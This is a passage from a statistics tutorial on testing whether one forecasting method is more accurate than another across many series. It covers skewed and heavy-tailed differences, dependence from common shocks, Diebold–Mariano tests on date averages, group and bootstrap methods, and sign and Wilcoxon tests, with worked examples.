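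This protection has limits even when the differences are symmetric. Benjamini (1983), in *Is the t test really conservative when the parent distribution is long-tailed?*, proved that the t-test is cautious for long-tailed symmetric distributions only when the critical value is large enough, and gave examples where it rejects too often at lower critical values. With symmetric differences, if exactly four of 100 series have large differences of equal size and the rest are close to zero, all four fall on the same side in one sample out of eight. Then t is about 2.03, just past the 5% cut-off of 1.98. Differences this uniform in size are rare in practice.

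Two methods with equal mean errors need not be exchangeable. Suppose A beats B by 1 unit on 99% of series and loses by 99 units on the other 1%. The mean difference in error, A minus B, is −0.99 + 0.99 = 0, so the null hypothesis is true. A sample of 50 independent series has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of including none of A's losses. Every difference in such a sample is −1, so the standard deviation is zero and t is infinitely negative. With a little noise in the differences, t would be finite but still huge, and the analyst would still conclude that A is better.

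With one failure among the 50 series, the mean difference is +1 and the standard error is 2, so t is only 0.5. B comes out significantly better only if there are at least five failures, which almost never happens. The nominal 5% test therefore has a false-positive rate of about 60%, and practically all of the false positives favour A.

More series would help in this case, but the problem returns if failures are rarer. The lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* use the same kind of two-valued distribution to show that, for any number of series, there is a population on which the t-test's false-positive rate is as close to 100% as one likes. On a collection as large as M3, the rate would reach 50% if A failed on about one series in 4,300 and those failures were large enough to cancel its usual advantage on average.

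### The result of Bahadur and Savage

A different test cannot solve this problem unless the population is restricted. In *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, Bahadur and Savage (1956) considered any family of distributions with finite means that includes every possible value of the mean and every mixture of its members. They proved that if a test of the mean has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for all distributions in such a family, its power is also at most 5% against every alternative, which is no better than ignoring the data and declaring a difference at random 5% of the time.

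The proof uses rare events much as the two-valued example does. Suppose A is better in some population and the test usually detects it. We can add a tiny proportion of series on which A fails so badly that the overall mean difference becomes zero. If the proportion is small enough, a sample of n series will almost certainly contain none of the added ones, so it will look like a sample from the original population. The test will therefore detect a difference about as often as before, but every detection will be a false positive. The argument holds even if all the distributions have finite variances and higher moments.

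Every useful test of a mean difference therefore requires an assumption about the unseen series. One option is to assume a known limit on the differences, as several tests mentioned by Müller do. sMAPE has such a limit, but when typical differences are a fraction of a point, a range of ±200 points still allows rare failures that are far larger. Another option is to assume that the tail has a regular shape, so that the largest differences in the sample provide information about even larger ones outside it. Knowledge of the methods can also help. A forecast that averages past values is unlikely to miss by a factor of a thousand, while one that extrapolates an exponential trend might.

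### How skewed are real forecast errors?

In *Tales from tails*, Spiliotis, Nikolopoulos and Assimakopoulos (2019) measured the sMAPE of eleven established methods on each series in the M3 data and on 10,000 series from ForeDeCk, a collection of more than 500,000 mostly business series. The errors of ETS, an automatic exponential smoothing method, were strongly skewed on both data sets. On M3, half were below 7.8%, but a tenth were above 31%. Of the four distributions Spiliotis and colleagues fitted, the lognormal came closest and the normal was the worst.

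These errors are for single methods, and the differences between two methods with very skewed errors can still be nearly symmetric. It matters more whether one method's errors have a longer tail than the other's. Holt's method is a clear example in the ForeDeCk results. It extrapolates a linear trend, whereas simple exponential smoothing forecasts a flat line, apart from any seasonal pattern.

| sMAPE on ForeDeCk, % | Mean | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
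|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt | 14.4 | 17.7 | 50.9 | 96.8 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 13.6 | 18.1 | 43.5 | 71.0 |
| Naive | 14.6 | 19.2 | 46.9 | 79.0 |

Holt's method has a better 75th percentile than the other two but a much worse 99th, presumably because its forecast is far off when a trend stops or reverses. It beats the naive forecast on average but has a heavier tail. A t-test comparing Holt's method with the naive forecast on a few dozen series could easily miss most of the effect of these large errors, which is much less likely with ten thousand series.

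The problem is more severe in finance. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, studied forecasts of *value at risk*, the return that a portfolio should fall below on only, say, 1% of days. Bauer used the Diebold–Mariano test with days rather than series as observations, but in the simplest simulations the days are independent, so the test works much like a paired t-test. The simulated returns follow a heavy-tailed t distribution. One forecaster knows this, while the other assumes a normal distribution and understates the risk.

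Bauer used the standard loss function for this kind of forecast, and it creates nearly the same pattern as the artificial example with gains of 1 and losses of 99. On days when the return stays above both forecasts, the wrong forecaster has the lower loss, by 0.01 times the gap between the forecasts. On the rare days when the return falls below both, the right forecaster has the lower loss, by 0.99 times the gap, and only these days can show which forecaster is right.

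| Days of data | Right forecaster significantly better | Wrong forecaster significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| 500 | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | 15.2% | 0.3% |

With a year of data, a significant result was about four times as likely to favour the wrong forecaster as the right one. Bauer then let volatility change over time, as it does in real markets. After 251 days, the test favoured the wrong forecaster in 10.1% of simulations and the right one in 0.5%. When the wrong forecaster came out ahead in a short sample, the estimated variance was often too small as well, which skews t. Forecasts of the 10% level are much easier to evaluate because bad days are ten times as common. In the simpler setting, with 2,500 days, the test favoured the right forecaster in 77% of simulations.

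### What has to be normal

The t-test does not require normal data, only that the statistic t follow its reference distribution closely enough. The main threat to that is skewness in the differences that is large relative to √n. Some papers on forecasting still state the condition as normality. Hewamalage and colleagues, for example, describe the Diebold–Mariano test as assuming normality of the data. Döhrn (2019), in *Comparing Forecast Accuracy in Small Samples*, warns that the Diebold–Mariano test rejects too often in small samples when the forecast errors have heavy tails.

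Hewamalage and colleagues also say that the central limit theorem does not justify using the t-test with root mean squared error, because of the square root. The square root is not a problem for a paired test across series. Each series contributes one difference between two root mean squared errors, and the theorem applies to the average of these differences as it does to the average of any others.

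A normality test is therefore a poor way to decide whether to use the t-test. With 3,000 series it will reject normality because of deviations that barely affect t, and with 15 it will often miss skewness that matters. Bounded scores are usually less troublesome. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) found that the t-test kept its nominal false-positive rate on simulated search-engine scores.

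### Müller's test for heavy tails

Like the t-test, Müller's test concerns the mean difference. It models the eight largest and eight smallest differences with extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave, and treats the average of the remaining differences as normally distributed.

Under the null hypothesis, the whole population has a mean of zero, so if the right tail is long, the middle must have a mean slightly below zero to balance it. The estimated shape of the tail determines how far below. An ordinary t-test counts a slightly negative middle as evidence for A, whereas Müller's test allows for the tail that would offset it. His test is significant only when a version of the usual t-test is also significant, so it can remove false positives but cannot add power.

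For samples of 50, the false-positive rate was 3.2% on the lognormal population and 5.2% on the Pareto, compared with 10.0% and 13.6% for the ordinary t-test. On the mixture with rare large values, the t-test's rate was 18.8%, and this test's was still 12.2%, falling to 7.9% with 100 observations and 3.2% with 500. This fits Bahadur and Savage's result, since a test cannot model a tail that is missing from the sample.

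Müller's confidence intervals can be longer than the ordinary ones even where the t-test already works. The difference is small for thin tails. With normal data, his intervals were 10% longer at n = 50 and practically the same length at n = 100. The difference is larger for symmetric heavy tails. On the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, his intervals were more than 40% longer at n = 50.

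The default version needs at least 50 independent observations, and a variant that models only four values in each tail works with 25. Both assume that the variance is finite. Müller provides Stata code and published the final paper in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025. The test suits an analyst who cares about the mean, has between 50 and a few hundred series, and sees a long tail on one side.

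### Checks to run on the differences

A *quantile plot* is the quickest way to see such a tail. It plots the n sorted differences against the values expected from a normal sample of the same size. Normal differences lie close to a straight line. If the tails are heavy but symmetric, the lowest points fall below the line and the highest rise above it by similar amounts, and the main problem for the t-test is lost power. If only one end bends away, the differences are skewed and the test's false-positive rate may differ from its nominal level.

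A rule such as "flag anything more than three standard deviations from the mean" is no substitute, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. In a sample of n, no value can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For ten series that limit is 2.85, so the rule can never flag anything, including the +10 in the running example, which is 2.80 standard deviations from the mean.

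The analyst can also recompute t with each series left out in turn. In the ten-series example, t is −0.30 with all series included. Leaving out the tenth series, where the difference is +10, changes t to −6.7, while leaving out any other gives a value between −0.09 and −0.26. The conclusion therefore depends on one series, and the next step is to find out what happened there. If the +10 is a data error, such as a missing decimal point, it can be corrected. If A really did forecast the series badly, the series belongs in the comparison, because dropping it would bias the mean in A's favour.

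In a large collection, leaving out one series at a time can miss a problem that several series share. It is more useful to compute the share of the variance that comes from the few most extreme differences. Each series' share is its squared deviation from the mean divided by the sum of all the squared deviations. In the ten-series example, the tenth series alone accounts for 87%. When the differences in a large collection are normal, the most extreme 1% of series account for about 8%. If they account for half or more, t depends mainly on those series, and the test has much less evidence behind it than n series would usually provide.

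These checks cannot detect a kind of failure that has not yet occurred, but we can still estimate how common such failures could be. If A has had no bad failure on 50 independent series, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still 5.8%, because 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, an average loss of 16 times A's usual advantage per failure would cancel the advantage. With 500 series the upper limit falls to 0.6%, and the average loss would have to be about 170 times the usual advantage. Someone who knows how the method works can often judge whether a loss of that size is plausible.

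## Dependence between series, regions and dates

The t-test can also go wrong when the differences are normally distributed, if the same shocks affect many of the series. The standard error s/√n then underestimates how much the mean difference varies, and adding more series of the same kind raises the false-positive rate.

### How many independent series a collection is worth

Suppose every difference has variance σ² and any two differences have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

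Var(d̄) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The t-test estimates σ²/n and leaves out the factor in brackets. With 100 series and ρ = 0.1, that factor is 10.9. Dividing n by it gives the *effective number of series*, here 9.2. So 100 series with this modest correlation provide about as much information about the mean difference as nine independent ones.

If the true mean difference is zero, the test statistic now has a standard deviation of √10.9, or 3.3, instead of 1. A nominal 5% test with a known σ would reject about 55% of the time. The t-test rejects 57% of the time because s is also slightly too small. A shock that moves all the differences together does not add to their spread, so the expected value of s² is only (1 − ρ)σ². The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

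| Correlation ρ | Series n | Effective number | False-positive rate of the 5% t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.2 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 97 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.3 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 9.2 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 10 | 91% |

As n grows, the effective number of series approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a collection the size of M3 is equivalent to about ten independent series, and so is a collection a hundred times larger. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice in a plot of two series, invalidates the test when there are thousands of series.

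Correlations usually vary from pair to pair, in which case their average replaces ρ. If the series fall into groups of m and are correlated only within each group, the factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For the ten products in ten shops that an analyst entered as 100 series, a correlation of 0.5 among the ten rows for each product gives a factor of 5.5. The 100 rows then carry about as much information as 18 independent series.

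A single column of differences does not reveal this dependence, because a shared shock adds a similar amount to every difference, just as a real advantage for one method would. The quantile plot stays straight, and leaving out one series at a time hardly changes t.

The relevant correlation is the one between the differences. Umbrella sales in two neighbouring towns may rise and fall together, but if both methods miss the same rainy month by the same amount, subtraction removes the shared error. According to *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2024), the forecast errors can be dependent to any degree, and only the dependence that remains in the differences matters.

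### Where the dependence comes from

Recessions, heat waves and price shocks are the most obvious source. Akgun and colleagues cite a study of the growth projections that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made for 2007 to 2012. The projections were systematically too high, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made similar mistakes. To describe such cases, they write the difference on series i at date t as

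d_it = μ_i + λ_i f_t + ε_it

Here μ_i is the lasting difference between the methods on series i, and f_t is a common factor, an unobserved shock that affects many series at once. The *loading* λ_i measures how strongly the shock affects the difference on series i, and ε_it is the rest. Averaging over many series removes ε_it, even if neighbouring series have similar values of it. It removes the common factor only if the loadings average to zero, as they would if a recession favoured A on half the series and B equally on the other half.

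Neighbouring regions often share weather, prices and customers. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, studied forecasts of PM10, airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across, at 425 monitoring stations in Europe. For each station, they scored how much the ranking of three forecasting models depended on how the models were evaluated. They then measured how closely each station's score resembled those of its nearest neighbours using Moran's I, which is close to zero if there is no geographical pattern. With five neighbours per station, Moran's I was 0.367, with a simulation-based p-value of 0.005.

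A total depends on the series it sums. Suppose an analyst tests 51 series, made up of 50 states and the national total, and method A forecasts 30 too high in every state while method B forecasts 20 too high. Their errors differ by 10 in each state and by 500 for the country. In a comparison of unscaled errors, the national total counts for as much as the 50 states together, although it adds no new information. The analyst can test the states and report the national result separately.

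Forecasts for overlapping periods also share shocks. If a series has independent monthly changes, the error of a naive forecast twelve months ahead is the sum of twelve changes. Two such forecasts made a month apart share eleven of those changes, so their errors have a correlation of 11/12, or 0.92. Errors at different horizons overlap in the same way, because the error twelve months ahead includes every change in the error eleven months ahead. An analyst with 100 series and 12 horizons therefore has at most 100 independent differences and should not enter 1,200 in the test. Averaging over the horizons first gives one difference per series. Monahan and da Silva ran 8,925 Diebold–Mariano tests, covering three pairs of models and seven horizons at each station, but reduced them to one decision per station before correcting for the number of tests.

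### When one date is enough

In many comparisons, the analyst cuts every series at only a single date. In *Comparing forecasting performance in cross-sections*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023) use a factor model to work out when a test on such data is valid.

Write each method's error on a series as λf + u, where f is the shock that all the series share, λ is the method's exposure to it on that series, and u is an error specific to the series, with mean zero. The difference in squared errors is then

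d = (λ_A² − λ_B²)f² + 2f(λ_A u_A − λ_B u_B) + (u_A² − u_B²)

If both methods are equally exposed to the shock on each series, λ_A equals λ_B and the f² term disappears. The shock remains in the middle term, but there it only multiplies errors that average zero and are independent across series. A bad year therefore makes the differences noisier without shifting their mean, and the ordinary t-test across many series is valid. With absolute errors, the shock cancels from the mean if u_A and u_B have the same distribution, but it is not enough for them to have the same average size.

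If the exposures differ, a large shock shifts the differences on all the series. Suppose A has an exposure of 1 on every series and B has none, but the variance of B's own errors is larger by 1. If the shock f varies from year to year with a standard normal distribution, the two methods have the same expected squared error averaged over many years. In any one year, however, the expected difference in squared error, A minus B, is f² − 1. In a year with f = 0 it is −1, and A will be significantly better on any large collection. In a year with f = 2 it is +3, and B will be significantly better. The shock is smaller than 1 in absolute value in about 68% of years, so A would come out better in roughly two years out of three and B in the rest. With enough series, the t-test would almost always find a significant difference, even though neither method is better in the long run.

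The test is still valid conditional on the shock, meaning that it correctly compares the two methods in the year that occurred. It can support the conclusion that A was more accurate in 2019 even when it can't support the conclusion that A is more accurate in general.

Qu and colleagues applied their methods to financial analysts' short-term earnings forecasts from six brokerage firms. Two brokerages often cover many of the same companies, which gives plenty of series for a single quarter, but a sudden downturn surprises analysts at both. The more similarly the two brokerages forecast the economy, the more of this surprise cancels out when their errors are compared. If one was more optimistic about every company, a test on that quarter's earnings supports a claim about that quarter only. The factor model can also split each brokerage's errors into a part due to common shocks and a part specific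 to the companies, so it can show whether a brokerage does better because it understands individual companies or because its general outlook happened to be right.

### Averaging over the series at each date

With several dates, the simplest remedy is to use dates instead of series as the observations. The analyst averages the differences d_it over the series at each date to get T numbers, D_1 to D_T, then runs the Diebold–Mariano test on them. Each average already reflects any correlation between the series on that date.

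MASE suits this procedure because each method's MASE is an average over dates of absolute errors divided by the same q. RMSSE takes a square root after averaging, so the analyst would test the scaled squared errors instead. If every series has a forecast at every date, the mean of the D_t equals the ordinary mean difference, and only its standard error changes.

Let D̄ be the mean of the T averages. The statistic is

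DM = D̄ / √(V/T), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_(h−1))

where γ₀ is the variance of the D_t and γ_k is the covariance between averages k dates apart. For forecasts h steps ahead, the sum stops at h − 1 because good forecasts made h or more dates apart have no future shocks in common. For large T, DM follows the normal curve if the two methods are equally accurate.

In small samples the test rejects too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies DM by

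√((T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T)

and compares the result with the t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 quarterly dates and forecasts four quarters ahead, the multiplier is 0.82. A DM of 2.2, which the normal curve would count as significant, becomes 1.8, and the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.09. For forecasts one step ahead the correction turns the Diebold–Mariano test into an ordinary t-test on the T averages.

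The estimate of V can be negative when T is small and h is large. *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, a companion paper by Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), uses the Newey–West estimator, which avoids negative values by giving less weight to covariances at longer gaps. The paper proves that the resulting test is valid for large T with any pattern of dependence between the series, as long as dependence between dates fades as the gap between them grows.

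Suppose 100 series each have one-step forecasts for eight quarters, and the quarterly averages of d are −0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0, −0.3, −0.2, +0.5 and −0.2. The mean is −0.1. If the 800 individual differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, a t-test that treats them as independent gives t = −2.8 and p = 0.005. The eight quarterly averages have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the standard error of their mean is 0.093, and a t-test on them gives t = −1.08 and p = 0.32. Something in the seventh quarter hurt A on many series at once, and eight quarters are too few to tell how often such quarters occur.

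The same numbers provide a rough estimate of the dependence. If the series were independent, averages of 100 differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The observed variance is about 6.9 times as large as that implies, and solving 1 + 99ρ = 6.9 gives a correlation ρ of about 0.06.

### Testing a few group means

An analyst with few dates but many regions or industries can instead divide the differences into K groups, take the mean of each and run a t-test on the K means with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Dependence within a group doesn't invalidate the test, because it affects only how variable that group's mean is, and the spread of the K means reflects this.

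Qu and colleagues build on a result by Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller, who also devised the heavy-tail test in the previous section. If the group means are independent and roughly normal, a 5% t-test on them has a false-positive rate of at most 5% with as few as two groups, even if some means are much noisier than others. At the 10% level, the equivalent guarantee holds only for up to 14 groups. When the means differ in noise, the false-positive rate tends to be below the nominal level.

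Testing at the group level reduces power, especially when there are few groups. To be significant at the 5% level, t has to exceed 12.7 with two groups, 2.78 with five and 2.14 with fifteen. The simplest version also weights all groups equally, so a country with three series has as much influence as one with a hundred, and the target quantity becomes the mean across countries.

The groups have to be independent, which is often plausible for periods separated by a gap but less so for regions. Six continents would be good groups for comparing weather forecasts, but poor ones for comparing sales forecasts during a global financial crisis.

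Even with independent groups, the group-mean test can miss real differences, because the group means cancel out if A is better in one group and worse by the same amount in another. This cancellation is appropriate when the question concerns the overall mean. To test whether the methods are equally accurate in every group, Akgun and colleagues use a joint test, which combines the squared group means so that opposite signs do not cancel.

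### How the tests perform in simulations

Akgun and colleagues simulated 2,000 panels for each of 25 combinations of 10 to 100 series and 10 to 100 dates. In every panel the two forecasters were equally accurate. In one design only neighbouring series were correlated, and in the other, two common shocks with an average loading of 1 also affected all the series. The table shows the false positive rate for 100 series at the nominal 5% level.

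| Test | Neighbours only, 10 dates | Neighbours only, 100 dates | Common shocks, 10 dates | Common shocks, 100 dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the series as independent | 13.5 | 11.4 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| Allows for correlation between nearby series | 8.4 | 6.3 | 59.3 | 58.0 |
| t-test on group means | 5.5 | 6.3 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| Diebold–Mariano on date averages | 10.0 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 4.7 |

The common shocks in this design are strong, giving two series a correlation of about 0.59. At that correlation, the variance formula predicts that a test that ignores dependence will have a false-positive rate of about 44% with 10 series and 80% with 100. The simulated rates were 43% to 49% with 10 series and 79% to 82% with 100. More dates do not help that test, because its standard error is wrong by the same factor however long the sample.

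The test on group means works well when only neighbours are correlated but fails when a shock affects every group. Testing the date averages is the only approach in the table that works in both designs, although with ten dates it still rejects too often using critical values from the normal distribution. When Akgun and colleagues used the t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, rejection rates stayed between 3.6% and 6.1% at every sample size, even with heavy-tailed errors on half the series. This version is valid only for forecasts whose differences are uncorrelated over time, usually one-step-ahead forecasts.

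The simulations also show that adding series helps much less when the series share common shocks. With common shocks and ten dates, the test on date averages detected a true difference in 74.5% of panels with 10 series and 79.0% of panels with 100. Doubling the dates to 20, with just 10 series, raised the detection rate to 93.1%. Without common shocks, going from 10 to 100 series raised the detection rate from 16.5% to 68.5%. An analyst choosing between collecting more series and more dates should therefore first find out how far the same shocks affect all the series.

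Testing the date averages protects against common shocks and loses little power when there are none. With 10 series, 100 dates and correlation only between neighbours, this test had a power of 63.5%, compared with 70.8% for the test that uses the distances between series. The distance-based test requires a correct measure of distance, which is easy to define for weather stations and hard for companies.

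Akgun and colleagues propose another test that estimates the common factors from the differences with principal components, a method that finds the few patterns over time that explain most of the variation. In the simulations, its power for the overall comparison was almost identical to that of the test on date averages, so the simpler date-average test seems preferable. They also suggest choosing among the tests by checking first for dependence between series and then for dependence over time, but they note that this may affect the false-positive rate. Using the date averages from the start avoids that problem.

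### OECD and IMF growth forecasts

Akgun and colleagues then compared the two organisations' forecasts of next year's economic growth in 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The OECD publishes its forecasts in June and the IMF in April. The average difference in squared error (OECD minus IMF) was 0.009, a tiny advantage for the IMF. In separate tests for each country, the difference was significant at the 10% level in four countries, when chance alone would produce about three. The OECD did better in Spain, and the IMF did better in Belgium, Hungary and Luxembourg.

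The differences were clearly correlated between countries. A standard criterion indicated six common factors, and the three largest all fell in 2009, during the financial crisis. The test statistic for the overall difference was 0.06 (p = 0.95) when the countries were treated as independent and 0.04 (p = 0.97) when calculated from the date averages. The mean difference was so close to zero that no correction to the standard error could change the conclusion. The IMF did slightly better for the G7, seven of the largest rich economies, and the OECD slightly better for the rest, but neither difference was significant in the joint test.

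The choice of error measure still matters after the analyst has dealt with dependence. In a second comparison, covering inflation in 127 countries from 1991 to 2019, the naive forecast was slightly more accurate than the IMF's on absolute errors, and the difference was statistically significant. On squared errors, the difference was not significant in the tests that allow for dependence.

Qu and colleagues compared the IMF's forecasts from 1990 to 2019 with those of Consensus Economics, which collects private-sector forecasts. For growth, they mostly could not distinguish the two in accuracy, except at the height of the crisis in 2008, when the IMF became relatively more accurate. An analyst with data from dozens of countries but only for 2008 might well have concluded that the IMF forecasts growth better in general.

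### Resampling whole regions

When the number of groups is moderate and their sizes vary, the analyst can estimate the uncertainty of the mean by resampling groups. Monahan and da Silva did this with their 425 European stations, which lie in 15 countries. To apply the procedure to differences between two methods, the analyst

1. draws 15 countries at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all;
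2. includes every station of each country drawn, as many times as the country appears;
3. computes the mean difference over all these stations;
4. repeats the process, for example 2,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

Resampling whole countries keeps each country's stations together, so the variation in the resampled means reflects the dependence within countries. The ordinary bootstrap draws single series and so, like the t-test, treats them as independent.

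Allowing for dependence between stations made the intervals much wider. Monahan and da Silva compared models fitted once with models refitted every month. At 35.3% of the 425 European stations, this choice changed which model was the most accurate on a majority of the seven horizons. Their interval for that share is 22.1% to 47.6%, about as wide as 54 independent stations would give. The usual formula for a proportion, which treats all 425 stations as independent, gives about 30.8% to 39.8%. For 365 monitors in the United States, with 38 states as blocks, the share was 31.5% and the interval 20.6% to 38.9%, equivalent to about 100 independent monitors.

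Those effective numbers may still be too high, because bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with as few as 15 blocks. Pollution also crosses borders, so a station near a frontier may have more in common with its foreign neighbours than with the rest of its own country. Larger blocks would reduce this problem, but there would be even fewer of them. Resampling countries also does not measure how the result would vary from year to year, because the study scored each station on the last two years of its record and every resample contains the same weather.

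### Groups chosen from the data

For both group means and block resampling, the analyst has to fix the groups in advance, for example by geography or industry. Choosing groups by looking at the differences can make A seem better for one kind of series and B for another, even when the differences are pure noise. If we draw 100 independent differences from a standard normal distribution and split them by sign, the roughly 50 positive differences have a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a t-test on them gives a t of about 9.

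The same mistake is harder to notice when a clustering algorithm forms the groups. In *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues (2026) study K-means, which sorts series into groups with similar average differences. In their simulations, tests that treated these groups as known beforehand rejected the null hypothesis far too often.

One remedy is to form the groups using some of the dates and test them on the rest. Akgün and colleagues also derive *selective* tests, which use all the dates and measure how unusual the gap between two groups is among data sets that would have led the algorithm to the same groups. When the groups were stable over time, both approaches controlled the false-positive rate, and splitting the dates had more power. When the relative accuracy of the methods changed partway through, only the selective tests remained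 valid. Akgün and colleagues also compared machine learning and time series methods with a simple autoregression for forecasting exchange rates against the US dollar, and found gains for some groups of currencies that the overall comparison had missed.

### One date and a strong common shock

No test can separate a lasting advantage from a common shock when all the series are observed on a single date. The mean difference is then the average of the μ_i, plus the average loading times f, plus a little noise. Adding series makes the estimate of that sum more precise but does not show how much of it is due to the shock. Akgun and colleagues adapt their tests for independent series and for correlated neighbours to a single date, but not their tests for common shocks, which need variation over time. Resampling regions does not help, because the shock is the same in all of them, and neither does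 a rank-based test, because the shock moves the typical difference as well as the mean.

The analyst can then limit the claim to that date, or argue from knowledge of the methods that shocks affect both equally. Two exponential smoothing methods that differ only in how they handle seasonality will probably miss a recession by about the same amount, while a smoothing method and a model that uses interest rates will probably miss it by different amounts.

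More dates are better, and a rolling-origin evaluation often yields several. The held-out periods should not overlap if the analyst wants to treat them as independent. Even a handful of dates helps, although with five the t-test on the per-date averages has only four degrees of freedom. If the series already end in different years, the analyst can group them by year and test the yearly means.

Skewness is a problem across dates as well as across series. If A is slightly better in normal quarters and much worse in recessions, it will look reliably better over 20 quarters without a recession. If the sample includes one recession, a single date may dominate the variance. The plots and leave-one-out checks for extreme series also apply to the date averages. With thousands of series, it is possible to estimate precisely how both methods did in that recession, but it is still the only one observed.

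## Rank-based tests for two methods

In a t-test every difference counts in proportion to its size, so one series can decide the result. Rank-based tests limit that influence. The *sign test* uses only which method won on each series, and the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the ranking of the differences by absolute size. In the ten-series example, where A wins on nine series and the tenth difference is +10, the sign test gives p = 0.021, Wilcoxon 0.084 and the t-test 0.77. The p-values are far apart because the tests assess different features of the differences.

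### The sign test

If each method is equally likely to win on any series, the winner on each series is like the toss of a fair coin, and the number of wins for A follows a binomial distribution. With ten series there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of winners. A wins all ten series in one of these sequences and exactly nine series in ten of them, so the chance of nine or more wins is 11/1,024. Including results equally lopsided in favour of B doubles this to 22/1,024, which gives the two-sided p of 0.021.

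Forecasters have long reported the "percentage better", the share of series on which a method beats a benchmark. Flores (1986), in *Use of the sign test to supplement the percentage better statistic*, proposed using the sign test alongside it.

The same method always wins a series under MASE as under unscaled MAE, so the sign test gives the same result with either measure, and a tiny divisor in MASE doesn't affect it. Using percentage errors can still change which method wins.

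The sign test's drawback is that a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10. When the differences are normal, it needs about 57% more series than the t-test to reach the same power.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Frank Wilcoxon's test of 1945 recovers much of that lost information. The analyst

1. sorts the differences by absolute size and gives the smallest rank 1 and the largest rank n;
2. adds up the ranks of the positive differences to get W⁺, and those of the negative differences to get W⁻;
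3. works out how often W⁺ would be at least this far from its expected value if the null hypothesis were true.

In the example, the nine negative differences have ranks 1 to 9 and the +10 has rank 10, so W⁺ is 10 and W⁻ is 45. Under the null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric around zero, so a difference of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative. All 1,024 ways of attaching signs to the ten ranks are therefore equally likely. W⁺ is 10 or less in 43 of them, for example when only rank 10 is positive or only ranks 1 and 9 are. The one-tailed probability is 43/1,024, or 0.042, and the two-sided p is 0.084.

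Larger collections do not require this counting because the distribution of W⁺ is close to normal. Rank i adds either i or 0 to W⁺ with equal probability, so its contribution has a mean of i/2 and a variance of i²/4. Summing over all ranks gives W⁺ a mean of n(n + 1)/4 and a variance of n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. The approximation is tolerable even with ten series, where the mean is 27.5, the standard deviation is 9.8, and p is 0.074 instead of the exact 0.084.

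The table shows how the three two-sided p-values respond when only the tenth difference changes.

| Tenth difference | Sign test | Wilcoxon | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.00004 |
| +0.3 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.0009 |
| +10 | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.77 |
| +1,000 | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.35 |

A narrow loss on the tenth series has little effect on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but in the sign test it counts as much as any other loss. Once the tenth difference is the largest in absolute size, making it a hundred times larger doesn't change the result of either test.

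When all n differences have the same sign, as in the first row, both rank-based tests give a two-sided p-value of 2/2ⁿ, the smallest either can produce. With five series that minimum is 0.0625, so neither test can be significant at the 5% level, however large the differences are.

*DPAL* (2026), a paper on adapting forecasting models to financial series after training, reached this minimum with eight data sets. For each data set, it averaged the logarithm of the ratio between the new method's squared error and the old one's over 15 combinations of model and horizon. This averaging is sensible because the 15 results share the same data and so are not independent. All eight averages favoured the new method under one of the existing adaptation schemes, so W⁺ was 0 and the one-sided p was 1/256, or 0.0039, the same as a sign test would have given.

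### Ties and zeros

Differences of equal absolute size each get the average of their ranks. Differences of exactly zero are harder to handle. They occur in forecasting when, for example, two methods both forecast zero for a slow-selling product or two automatic procedures choose the same model.

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) recommended Wilcoxon's test for comparing two machine learning methods and applied it to an example with 14 data sets. A tuned version of a decision-tree method scored higher than the original on ten, lower on two and the same on two. Demšar split the ranks of the two ties evenly between the two rank sums, which came to 93 and 12. With 14 data sets, a difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so this one was.

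Other versions of the test drop the zeros, which leaves 12 data sets with rank sums of 71.5 and 6.5. This result is also significant. The choice does matter in the sign test, where dropping the zeros gives 10 wins out of 12 and p = 0.039, while splitting them gives 11 out of 14 and p = 0.057. An analyst who expects zeros should choose the treatment before seeing the results and check which one the software uses.

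### The Hodges–Lehmann estimate

A p-value should be reported with an estimate of the difference, but the mean is the wrong estimate for Wilcoxon's test. The right one follows from another way of computing W⁺, which *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) includes in its description of the test. W⁺ is the number of pairs of series, counting each series paired with itself, whose two differences have a positive sum. The ten series in the example make 55 pairs. The sum is positive for the ten pairs that include the tenth series and negative for the other 45, so W⁺ is again 10.

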